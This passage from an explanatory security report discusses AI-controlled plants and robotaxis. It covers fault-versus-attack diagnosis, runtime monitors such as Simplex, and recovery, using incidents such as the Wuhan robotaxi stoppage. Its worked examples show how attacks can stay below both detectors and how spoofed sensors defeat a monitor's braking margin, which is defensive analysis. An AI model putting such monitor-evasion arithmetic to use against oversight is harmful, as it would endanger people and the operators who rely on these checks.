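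People also mistake faults for attacks. In November 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre blamed hackers for a burnt-out water pump after finding a login from a Russian address. *Wired* reported that the login belonged to a contractor who had checked the system while on holiday in Russia, five months before the pump failed. Federal investigators found no evidence of an intrusion, and a phone call to the contractor would have settled the matter sooner.

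### Smoke, water and closed lanes

Several failures of driverless cars could have passed for attacks. On 20 June 2026 an empty car run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into a fire scene that was hidden by heavy smoke and where firefighters hadn't yet placed cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed under remote guidance. Zoox's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), its defect report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Zoox found no similar event in its records and updated the software on all 105 affected vehicles.

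A car that reacts badly to smoke can get in firefighters' way. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA wrote to robotaxi companies about multiple cases of their cars driving into active emergency scenes.

In April, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek (Ferrell, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected water that it might not be able to cross, and it slowed down without stopping. A bystander might have concluded that the sensors had missed the water or that someone had interfered with them, and an investigator who examined only the cameras would have been looking at the wrong part of the system.

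Waymo responded by restricting where and when its 3,791 cars could drive, and was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* says a software patch failed to solve the flooding problem.

The construction-zone incidents looked more like a coordinated attack. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one in Phoenix on 11 April, five there on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo attributed this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The cars made the same mistake because they ran the same software, so matching behaviour across cars was not evidence that the behaviour was correct.

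Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. An intruder who kept access after the update could have caused similar incidents, but an incomplete repair is a much simpler explanation.

Phantom braking, in which a car brakes for a danger that doesn't exist, is hard to distinguish from braking caused by a projected image or a spoofed lidar echo. According to NHTSA, Zoox recalled software in March 2025 that, in the company's words, might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". A software update corrected the problem.

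None of these recall filings mentions an attacker. The companies made the diagnoses themselves, but each had the car's internal records, which a roadside witness would not have.

### Slow change that resembles tampering

A model can also become less accurate even if nobody has altered it. CISA and its partners call this model drift and say it happens when a model receives data unlike its training data, for example after a change in production.

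Suppose scale builds up in a heat exchanger and reduces the heat transfer by 0.1% a day. The plant's model is based on a clean exchanger, so its predictions are about 3% off after a month. An attacker who shifted a flow reading by 0.1% a day could cause a similar error.

The team can start by comparing the model file with its signed release. If they match, nobody has altered the file, but somebody may still be altering the model's inputs. Next, the team can clean the exchanger. If scale caused the error, most of it will disappear at once, and a similar exchanger that has run for half as many hours should show about half the drift. A falsified flow reading will stay wrong after the cleaning.

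Frequent retraining can hide both scale buildup and tampering, because the model learns to treat recent readings as normal. If engineers accept a change of 0.5% at each weekly retraining, the total can reach 30% in a year without any single change looking suspicious. They need to keep the original model and a set of trusted readings, and limit both the weekly change and the total.

### A detector at each end of the loop

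Xue and colleagues propose separating faults from attacks with two detectors. The one at the controller works like the residual test for the water tank and checks whether the incoming reading fits the commands the controller has sent. The one at the plant does the reverse. It runs a copy of the controller, gives it the reading taken on site, and checks whether the incoming command is the one the copy would have sent:

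$$r_u = u_a - \hat u$$

Here $u_a$ is the command that reaches the plant, and $\hat u$ is the command the copy calculates. Their difference, $r_u$, is the plant-side residual. Each detector has its own alarm threshold.

| Controller-side alarm | Plant-side alarm | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal operation |
| Yes | No | Fault |
| No | Yes | Stealthy attack |
| Yes | Yes | Fault and stealthy attack |

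In the chlorine dosing example, each extra litre per hour raises the chlorine level by 0.1 milligrams per litre, and the controller cuts the dose by 5 litres per hour for every milligram per litre above target. If a worn pump delivers too much, the reading rises and sets off the controller-side alarm. The plant-side alarm stays silent because the controller and its copy both receive the true reading and calculate the same command.

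Suppose an attacker adds 2 litres an hour to the command and subtracts 0.2 from the reading on its way back. The controller receives a normal reading and raises no alarm. The copy at the plant receives a reading 0.2 too high and calculates a command 1 litre an hour lower than usual. The command that arrives is 2 litres an hour higher than usual, so the plant-side residual is 3 litres an hour.

To hide from both detectors, the change to the command, $a_u$, and the change to the reading, $a_y$, would have to satisfy two equations:

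$$a_y = -0.1\,a_u \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_u = 5\,a_y$$

Together they give $a_u = -0.5\,a_u$, which is true only if $a_u = 0$, meaning the attacker changes nothing. Xue and colleagues prove a general version for attacks that add a signal to the commands and readings of a linear system. With noise, however, a small attack can stay below both thresholds.

The proof requires an accurate linear model of the plant and the controller, and the alarm thresholds assume normally distributed noise. The setpoint must also be zero or follow a fixed pattern, because the plant side usually doesn't receive setpoint changes in real time. This seriously restricts the method's use in a plant whose AI optimiser keeps changing the setpoints. The plant-side copy would have to receive those changes over a link that the attacker can't alter.

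Xue and colleagues tested the detectors only in simulation, using a linear model of a drone. A covert attack set off only the plant-side alarm, a fault set off only the controller-side alarm, and the two together set off both. But when a fault occurred during a replay attack, it set off only the plant-side alarm, because the recorded readings hid the fault. A team that followed the table would then isolate the network and might leave a failing machine running. The researchers also tuned the controller to make covert attacks easier to detect, both in the drone model and in a model of an electrical circuit. Neither simulation shows how often the method would misdiagnose events in a working plant.

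The base rate of attacks also affects what share of alarms are false. If chance sets off the plant-side alarm once every 20 days and an attack happens once every 100 days, the line gets five false attack alarms for each real attack.

A more basic weakness is that both detectors depend on the reading taken on site being correct. If someone warms a thermometer with a heat gun or spoofs a satellite receiver, the false value enters the loop before either detector can check it. The controller and its copy then match, and the table classifies the attack as a "fault".

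### Three records of the same reading

A second method is to look for the point at which a value changed. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* for the software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. Each measurement leaves a record at the field instrument, in the network traffic and in the software's log.

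If all three records show the same abnormal value, the equipment probably has a fault. If the network record differs from the instrument's, someone may have altered the value in transit, an attack called false data injection. If the value arrives intact but changes unexpectedly inside the program, an attacker may have corrupted the program's memory.

The method starts with the abnormal quantity in an incident report. Software traces which inputs could have affected that quantity in the program and which commands depend on it, then draws the connections as a graph. For the example program, the software reduced the graph from 57 points to 41 by removing unimportant steps. An analyst picks the paths relevant to the incident. The software compares the recorded values along those paths with each other and with the normal range, and the analyst decides on the cause.

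Ahsan and colleagues worked through five invented incidents.

| True cause | What the records show | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | All three give a magnitude of about 1.97 million, far outside the normal range | Fault |
| False data injection | The instrument gives 1.16 million; the network and software records give 1.43 million | False data injection |
| Memory corruption | The incoming values are normal, but reactive power changes unexpectedly inside the program | Memory corruption |
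| Memory corruption | All three records agree on a slightly unusual value, but active power changes unexpectedly inside the program | Memory corruption |
| Equipment fault, plus a packet altered to mislead the analyst | The instrument gives 1.97 million; the network and software records give 1.90 million | False data injection, which is wrong |

In the fourth case, an analyst who checked only the three records, without tracing the value through the program, would have suspected a fault. In the last case, the analyst is right that someone tampered with the data but wrong about what caused the failure, so security staff would hunt for the intruder while the equipment kept failing. The analyst could have avoided the mistake by also checking whether the instrument's own value was normal, because 1.97 million was abnormal before anyone altered the packet.

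Four correct diagnoses out of five don't establish an accuracy rate, because the researchers wrote the event sequences, knew the true causes and designed the last case to fail. They say no suitable benchmark exists and plan to build one with an industry partner.

Measurement noise can distort the normal range and make the method choose the wrong match. Missing network or instrument records can hide the cause. Gaps in the program's own records often matter less because the altered value shows up again in later steps. Small clock errors are usually harmless because the method uses only the order of events.

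A spoofed sensor would also defeat this method, because all three records would contain the same false value. Both methods are best at finding changes made after the measurement, so a team also needs evidence from outside the control loop.

### Working through an alarm

Once the machine is in a safe state, the team copies its memory, logs and recent sensor data before anyone restarts it. The team can then compare sensors that work on different principles. If a tank's level sensor reads 2.0 metres, while a pressure gauge at the bottom and the flow meters both indicate 2.6, the problem is probably in the level sensor or its connection. But if all the readings travel over one network, an intruder could have altered the two that agree, so somebody should read the gauge on site or check a recorder that isn't on that network.

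The next comparison, with neighbouring machines or cars, often narrows down where the cause lies, though a fault can affect the same group as an attack.

| What misbehaves | Ordinary cause | Attack with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One car, wherever it goes | Damaged sensor or wiring | Break-in to that car |
| Every car that passes one place | Smoke, flooding or a confusing road layout | Altered sign, projector or spoofing transmitter nearby |
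| Every car with one software version | Programming error | Backdoor or malicious update |
| Every car that uses one remote service | Outage or bad map | Takeover of the service |

Cars with different sensors or software make the best comparison. If a human driver and another company's robotaxi also slowed down at the same spot, there was probably something on the road.

The team then looks for logins, commands and updates shortly before the event, though these may be coincidences. If engineers log in 20 times a day at random times, there is a 13% chance that at least one login falls in the ten minutes before any given alarm. Even if every attack began with a login, finding one in that window would multiply the odds of an attack by less than 8. A login that the account's owner denies making is much stronger evidence.

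Investigators also need to check how closely the clocks agree. If the log puts a valve command two seconds before a pressure drop but the clocks may differ by five seconds, the log doesn't show which came first. The command may have caused the drop, or the controller may have issued the command in response to it.

Finally, the team reruns the recorded data through a trusted copy of the software on an isolated computer. If the copy makes the same mistake, the cause is in the input or the released software. If it behaves correctly, the original machine may have had altered software, failing hardware or a timing problem. The team repeats the test several times because small timing differences can change the output. Engineers can also remove part of the input, such as the lidar points that formed a phantom obstacle, to see whether the car would still have braked. Neither test shows whether those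 points came from a spoofing device or a reflection.

### What can remain undecidable

If an attack and a fault would leave identical records, no analysis of those records can tell them apart. A witness or a separate camera might show which one occurred.

When the evidence doesn't establish a cause, investigators should record the event as undetermined but still look for patterns among such events. Suppose a fleet has 4,000 unexplained braking events spread over 2,000 junctions, an average of two each. If the events were random and equally likely at every junction, the chance that at least one junction had ten or more would be only about 9%. A junction with ten is therefore worth a visit, although the cause may be something other than an attack, such as a reflective shop window.

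### Records to keep before anything happens

Most of these comparisons are impossible unless the operator has already been keeping the right records.

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Readings stored at the sensor and again at the controller | Whether a value changed on the way |
| Commands stored at the sender and again at the machine | Whether the machine received the intended command |
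| Network traffic | Which device sent a value, and when |
| The model's version, inputs and outputs | Whether a trusted copy makes the same decision |
| Logins, program changes and site visits | Who could have caused a change |
| Clock corrections | Which event came first |
| Repairs, calibrations and weather | Whether wear or conditions explain the event |
| Trusted copies of programs, models and normal readings | What has changed since the system was known to be sound |

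CISA and its partners add that the logs should identify an AI system separately from human users and ordinary machines. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether an engineer or the optimiser changed a setpoint. The operator should also send copies to storage where no one on the control network can edit old entries, because an intruder who can rewrite every log can make an attack look like a fault.

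A plant's records take up little storage. Recording 200 values every second at 8 bytes each takes about 138 megabytes a day, or 50 gigabytes a year. A car whose sensors produced a gigabyte a second would fill 3.6 terabytes an hour, so it might keep only the last ten minutes and save them when an alarm sounds. Those ten minutes would miss the start of a slow drift, so the car also needs to keep small summaries for months, such as the average disagreement between its cameras and lidar on each trip.

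## Limiting what a deceived controller can do

Some attacks will get past every alarm, and others will do damage before anyone works out what is happening. A plant or vehicle therefore needs limits that hold even when its controller is acting on false information. These range from a steel block that stops a robot arm to software that takes over from the AI. The last resort is usually to stop the machine, which can itself be dangerous.

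### Hardware limits and safety systems

The most dependable limits are physical and work without a computer. A steel block can keep a robot arm out of a walkway, and a relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel overcomes a spring. On the chlorine dosing line, the target is 1.0 milligrams per litre. A pump that can deliver at most 15 litres an hour can't raise the level above 1.5, even if an intruder controls both the PLC and the optimiser.

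This limit assumes a normal flow of water. If the flow halves, the same pump can produce 3 milligrams per litre, so the team would also wire a flow switch directly to the pump's power supply. The World Economic Forum opinion article *AI is interacting with the real world* recommends such limits because they work independently of the AI's decisions. Like the key switches on PLCs, these limits are awkward at an unmanned site. If dirtier water in summer needs 20 litres an hour, somebody has to go there and change the pump.

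A safety instrumented system can enforce more complicated limits, such as a maximum temperature that depends on the pressure. It has its own sensors, its own small computer and its own valve or switch. Often three sensors measure the same quantity, and the system shuts the process down when two of the readings exceed the limit. One faulty sensor can't block a shutdown or cause a needless one, but an attacker who can falsify all three readings over one network can do either. The intruders behind Triton targeted the safety controllers themselves.

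A safety system can act without knowing why a process has gone wrong, but only once the process crosses a safety limit. A deceived optimiser could spoil every batch or wear out a compressor without crossing one of those limits.

### A simple controller that takes over

Safety systems usually shut the process down, but the Simplex architecture can keep a machine running by switching to a simpler controller. A high-performance controller, which can be a neural network that nobody has proved safe, normally runs the machine. A monitor watches for danger and can hand control to a safety controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment and for updating control software while the equipment was running.

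*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the monitor's purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying the controller. This helps security because the monitor tracks where the machine is heading, so it can stop a dangerous command whether the cause is poor training, a backdoor or an instruction hidden in a work order.

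The safety controller can be crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs only one predefined manoeuvre, a roll and a pull-up.

Deciding when to switch is harder, because the monitor must leave the safety controller enough time to prevent a crash without switching so early that the AI hardly ever drives. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) bases this decision on the reachable set, which contains every position the vehicle could get to in the next few moments. The monitor switches if this set touches an obstacle or the reachable set of another vehicle.

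The original design requires both the monitor and the safety controller to be correct. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that a provably safe controller can be difficult to build, and proposes a version in which the safety controller may also be wrong. Before the AI's next command goes out, the monitor checks whether a planned sequence of commands from the safety controller could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. If not, the machine carries out the last sequence that passed the check. The paper proves that this keeps the machine safe despite errors in either controller. However, the check starts from the machine's measured position and speed, so false measurements can let a dangerous sequence pass.

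In traditional Simplex, the safety controller stays in charge once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it after it has produced an unsafe command. The paper applies this method to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas. Returning control automatically makes sense after a chance error, but after an attack it would give the attacker another try, and retraining on spoofed readings would let the attacker shape what the network learns. Security teams should require a person's approval for both steps.

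### The switching distance, with numbers

Suppose an AI is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the safety controller can only brake. The monitor has to take over while the car can still stop, which means switching as soon as

$$d \le vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

Here $d$ is the measured distance to the obstacle, $v$ is the speed, $T$ is the total delay before the brakes act, $a$ is the deceleration and $m$ is a safety margin. At 20 metres a second (45 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 33.3 metres. With a margin of 2 metres, the monitor takes over when the measured distance falls to 45.3 metres.

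Now suppose an attacker adds 5 metres to the distance sensor's readings. When the reading reaches 45.3 metres, the obstacle is really 40.3 metres away, and the car needs 43.3 metres to stop. The car has 3 metres less than it needs, so it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{2 \times 6 \times 3}$, or 6 metres a second (13 mph).

The team can restore the margin by taking over 5 metres earlier. The table shows what this costs at different speeds.

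| Speed | Distance before the brakes act | Braking distance | Takeover distance | Takeover distance allowing for a 5 m error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 8.3 m | 15.3 m | 20.3 m | 33% |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 33.3 m | 45.3 m | 50.3 m | 11% |
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 75 m | 92 m | 97 m | 5% |

On a freeway the extra distance hardly matters. In a narrow street full of parked vans, the safety controller would keep interrupting the AI.

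A self-driving car's braking margin, the extra distance it leaves in case a sensor has been spoofed, should be based on the threshold of its sensor alarm. If the car compares its lidar with its radar and raises an alarm when their distance readings differ by more than 5 metres, an attacker who can spoof only the lidar can shift its reading by just under 5 metres without setting off the alarm. Noisier sensors need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, so the car must brake earlier. If the attacker can falsify both sensors, or make the obstacle disappear from both, no margin is large enough.

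The other inputs matter as much. If the speed reading is 10% too low, the monitor takes over at 38 metres and the car hits the obstacle at 8 metres a second. On a wet road that allows only half the assumed deceleration, the impact speed is 13.7 metres a second, more than twice the impact speed with the spoofed distance. The monitor therefore needs a margin for wet roads in addition to any margin for attacks.

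### When the limits share a weakness with the AI

A monitor that uses the AI's own list of obstacles is easy to build, because the car has already computed the list. But if an adversarial patch hides a lorry from the perception model, the monitor will miss it too, and an engineer could mistake their agreement for confirmation that the road is clear.

A controller and its safety layer may share more than sensors. The tests in the table should be run on a closed track or a spare production line.

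| What they share | How one attack defeats both | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor | The AI and the monitor receive the same false distance | Falsify the sensor's signal and see whether the safety controller still acts |
| A network | Forged readings reach both, or heavy traffic delays the shutdown command | Overload and then disconnect the network, and try to trigger a shutdown |
| A computer | Malware or a crash stops both | Halt the main computer while the machine is moving |
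| An update account | One malicious release changes both | Try to change the safety software from the account that updates the AI |
| A power supply | A power cut disables both | Cut the power and see whether the valves and brakes move to a safe position |

Full separation costs money, particularly when every car in a fleet needs another sensor, but the extra sensor doesn't have to be good enough to drive with. A basic forward radar on its own wiring can detect that something solid is ahead and trigger the brakes. The car would also brake for some harmless metal objects that the AI would correctly ignore, so the team would have to accept extra stops.

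### The night the robotaxis stopped in Wuhan

As a last resort, an automated vehicle that can't continue safely enters a minimal risk condition. This is often a stop, and how safe it is depends heavily on where the car stops.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m., and videos showed cars on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing, according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that the cars stopped where they were, some in the fast lane, instead of pulling over. Counts of the cars range from 80 to about 200, and the police figure is more than 100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage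 in China's Wuhan*.

One passenger saw an on-screen message saying that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that help was coming and eventually got out alone. The doors opened, but some people stayed inside because traffic was passing on both sides. One man called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* describes another man stuck between lorries on an elevated road. After nearly two hours his car drove itself to the shoulder, and the police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11 p.m.

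Landymore's *Dozens of Robotaxis In China Stop Dead in the Middle of Roads* cites a *Wired* report of at least three collisions. The police reported no injuries. In one collision, a driver hit the back of a robotaxi after the car in front suddenly changed lanes to avoid it. This can happen even to a driver who keeps a sensible distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, 40 metres apart, and the first swerves when it is 15 metres from the robotaxi. The second driver then has 55 metres in which to stop. With 1.5 seconds to react and the same braking as before, stopping takes 63 metres, so the second car hits the robotaxi at 10 metres a second (22 mph) unless it can swerve too.

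That night, the police blamed a system malfunction and said they were still investigating. Two conflicting explanations have appeared since. ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), published 100 days later, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered the moving cars to stop and collect data. The motoring site Carscoops attributes that version to one unnamed source.

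Staff told passengers there was a network problem, which fits the first explanation, but they may not have known the cause. Baidu had not published the cause or described its repairs by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Outsiders cannot determine the cause without Baidu's records.

The two explanations need different fixes. If the cars stopped because they lost contact, they need to be able to reach a safe place using only their onboard systems, as a mandatory Chinese standard drafted in June would require. If they stopped because of a command, each car should wait until it is out of moving traffic before obeying such a command, and no single account should be able to stop 100 cars at once. The car that later drove itself to the shoulder suggests that at least some of them could have pulled over much sooner.

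Baidu's Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the day after the evening outage. Regulators then stopped issuing new permits nationwide, so no robotaxi company could add cars or enter another city, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Permits were available again by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Tessier's *Robotaxis en Chine* (2026) describes a test licence for the company Momenta in Shenzhen. Apollo Go's cars returned to three outer districts of Wuhan in August, after four months.

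### Power cuts and people in the road

In December 2025, a failure in equipment that Waymo didn't control caused a similar stoppage of its robotaxis in San Francisco. A power cut switched off traffic lights across the city, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times. Employees had to retrieve 64 of them. Landymore reports that the stalled cars hindered emergency vehicles but caused no major collisions, and suggests that highways made the Wuhan stoppage more dangerous. Jungco reports in *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Strands Riders in Wuhan* that Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

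A single person can also stop a robotaxi by standing near it. In the *New York Times*, Griffith describes a man who attacked a Waymo carrying three passengers in San Francisco in January 2026. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill them. The passengers called the police and Waymo, which said it wouldn't direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and the car drove off once he stepped away.

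In Los Angeles, five men on electric bicycles surrounded another Waymo for about five minutes and demanded that the passenger open the doors. This passenger felt safe with the doors locked and thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. In 2024, a man in San Francisco disabled a stopped car by covering its sensors while people were inside. Waymo calls the January attack a rare occurrence.

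People can do the same in moving traffic. Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) describes a couple on a motorcycle who swerved in front of a driverless cab and forced it to brake hard.

Waymo is right not to let its cars drive at people, because software can't reliably tell an attacker from a confused pedestrian. It has a weaker case for refusing to reverse when the road behind is clear. But attackers could easily herd a car that backs away from anyone who approaches, so a rule that allows reversing needs to limit the distance.

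### Attacks that aim for the stop

An attacker needs precise control to make a robotaxi drive to a chosen place, but may need only a doubtful sensor reading, a lost connection or a person in the road to stop it. Making cars more cautious therefore makes some attacks easier. In the braking example, the extra 5 metres protect against a sensor that overestimates distance, but an attacker who makes the sensor underestimate it can make the car brake even farther from an obstacle.

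If a plant shuts down at every alarm, an intruder who can push one reading over the threshold can likewise halt production at will. Even without an attacker, one false alarm every 20 days means 18 shutdowns a year. If each lasts six hours, the plant loses about 110 hours of production. If the plant instead responds first by disconnecting the optimiser and running on fixed setpoints at 97% of normal output for the same six hours, it loses the equivalent of about 3 hours a year. Weak evidence can justify a response that loses little production, but the plant should shut down fully only when it reaches a safety limit or the evidence is much stronger.

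Cars can respond in stages too. One that loses contact with the cloud can finish crossing a junction, slow down, leave the freeway and park, because it doesn't need the cloud to steer. If its sensor data also seems unreliable, it has fewer options, and stopping in the lane may be the least bad one. Developers should reserve that for when the car can't detect its surroundings well enough to reach the shoulder.

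Operators also need to plan for clearing stopped cars from the road. If ten crews each take half an hour to reach and move a car, 100 cars take five hours. In Wuhan, some passengers waited nearly two hours. An attacker who wants to block a city may choose rush hour, when crews take longer to arrive, so operators should measure arrival times in heavy traffic.

### The joint guidance on AI in plants

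The guidance that CISA and eight other agencies issued on 3 December 2025 deals with several of these problems. It is voluntary and covers AI in critical infrastructure, and it has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and how staff can come to depend on it.
2. Consider whether a plant needs AI at all, and whether an established technology would do the job.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
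4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. If AI does update control logic, they suggest adding points where a person can step in, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or another sensor gives a conflicting reading. They also say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

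Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance which performance and safety thresholds trigger the switch. This arrangement closely resembles Simplex, with the plant's existing PLC program as the safety controller. The agencies add that contracts should let the operator, not the supplier, decide when to switch AI features off.

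The agencies prefer that the plant push readings out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way into the plant. They recommend one-way transfer for readings that go to business networks. One-way transfer, for example through a data diode, suits a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance, but not an optimiser outside the plant that has to send setpoints back in.

### Can a human step in at an unmanned site?

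The call for human intervention works only if somebody can act before the damage is done. In the earlier water tank example, an attacker who stayed just below the alarm threshold could raise the real level by 30 cm a minute. If the water starts 1.5 metres below the rim, the tank overflows after five minutes. An operator in a remote control room might spend all of that time comparing readings, and a technician 40 minutes away would arrive too late. With the slower drift of 6 cm a minute, the tank takes 25 minutes to overflow, which is long enough for the remote operator to prevent it but not for the technician to get there.

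A float switch wired to the inlet valve would stop either attack in about a second, even if nobody is watching. Another weakness of the operator's remote command is that it may travel over the network the intruder controls.

Having a person approve each of the AI's decisions is also impractical. An optimiser that changes its setpoint every five minutes makes 288 changes a day. Checking them at ten seconds each takes 48 minutes, so one person responsible for 20 such lines would need 16 hours a day. People who approve hundreds of nearly identical changes soon stop reading them, so a slow manipulation would probably get through.

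At an unmanned site, the agencies' advice therefore can't be the main protection against attacks that last minutes. People are more useful for decisions that can safely wait, such as setting the limits in advance, approving a change that goes beyond them, and deciding when the AI gets control back. They can do more at a site with a slow process and a well-staffed control room.

Manual control is also a weaker fallback than it appears. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, and a plant built to run unattended may never have had staff with those skills. Conventional automation is a more realistic fallback, but its settings also go out of date. Running the plant without AI for one day a month would show whether the fallback still works, though the plant would be slightly less efficient that day.

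### Getting back to a known good state

Recovery starts with cutting off the intruder's access to the plant while keeping the plant's safety functions working. The team disconnects remote access, removes the AI's permission to write setpoints, and copies the evidence before erasing anything. If a car has passengers inside, the operator brings it to a safe place before disconnecting it.

CISA and its partners tell operators to record a known good state in advance, so that they know when to restore from a backup. But if the intruder arrived 40 days ago and the plant keeps backups for 30 days, every backup may contain the intruder's changes. If a model is retrained weekly, restoring last month's version achieves little when the next retraining uses the same poisoned archive, so the team also has to restore or discard the suspect data.

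Passwords and keys also need replacing, or the intruder can simply log in again. The agencies advise operators to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, but they leave the restart sequence to each plant. For the dosing line, a cautious sequence would be:

1. Check the safety system's program against a trusted copy, then trigger each shutdown on purpose to confirm that it works.
2. Reload the PLCs and compare their sensors with instruments that weren't on the network.
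3. Run the pump on fixed setpoints with a person at the site.
4. Reconnect the optimiser so that it can only recommend setpoints, and compare these with what the operators choose.
5. Let it write setpoints again within narrow limits, and widen them gradually.

A fleet can restart in stages too, as Apollo Go did by returning first to the outskirts of Wuhan. Suppose 40 repaired cars run for seven and a half days without a repeat of the failure. Those 300 car-days give 95% confidence that the failure occurs less than once per 100 car-days. At that rate, there could still be up to 40 failures a day in a fleet of 4,000 cars, so the operator needs to expand in several steps. Even a long trial can miss a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear, or a failure that occurs only when thousands of cars contact the same server.

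After an attack, the plant should also set aside everything made since the last check that the attacker couldn't have falsified. That check may have been long before the first alarm. If a false temperature affected a whole batch, a few laboratory tests may be enough to reveal it. Selective tampering is much harder to find. The World Economic Forum article describes a hypothetical compromised robot that puts the wrong medicines into correctly labelled containers. If 1 container in 100 is wrong, inspectors have to open about 300 at random for a 95% chance of finding an error, or about 3,000 if 1 in 1,000 is wrong.

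Finding no errors in such a sample doesn't show that the remaining medicines are safe to sell, so the company would have to check every container or destroy the stock. The checks mustn't rely on the plant's own inspection cameras if the intruder could have reached them. Goods that have already left the plant need a recall, which is possible for numbered machine parts but not for drinking water. A water company can only warn its customers, flush the pipes and test the tap water.

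## Judging whether the evidence of security is good enough

Regulators, insurers and buyers usually have to judge a system's security before anyone has seriously attacked it, relying mostly on tests that the seller chose and paid for. Even a long test report can leave large gaps, so it helps to know what each kind of test can show.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table starts with the tests furthest from the real machine. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a simulated road or plant and feed it false signals.

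| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | Whether an input fools one model | What the car or plant then does |
| Simulation | Whether the rest of the software corrects the error or makes it worse | Whether real light, sensors and machinery behave like the simulated ones |
| Hardware in the loop | Whether the real controller reacts correctly and in time | Whether an attacker could get the false signal through a real lens or antenna |
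| Closed course or spare production line | Whether a physical attack changes what the real machine does | Traffic, weather and wear that the site lacks |
| Test of the commercial product | Whether the version on sale resists the attack | Later versions and other attacks |
| Operating record | How often the system fails in ordinary use | Resistance to attacks that nobody has tried |

Independent tests of the commercial product are the best evidence about deliberate attacks. The operating record is among the weakest, although it is the best evidence about ordinary faults.

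A successful attack is also stronger evidence against a system when the test is closer to the finished product. If a patch fools a model on photographs, the next step is to test the car, because sign-hiding patches worked about one-eighth as often on production cars as the original papers suggested. If the patch makes a production car drive through a stop sign, the regulator has enough evidence to refuse approval without further tests.

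New UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to show that their simulations and track tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. One way is to perform the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator, then compare the results. But a simulator that predicts braking distances to within a metre may still be wrong about how an image projected onto wet asphalt looks. To test an attack that uses such images, the manufacturer needs to compare the simulated attack with a real one on the track.

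The testers' knowledge matters as much as the test setting. A buyer should ask what the testers knew about the system, how long they had to test it, and whether they were free to publish a failure.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose testers attack a car 300 times and never succeed. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence:

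$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is about 1%. One success in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no successes.

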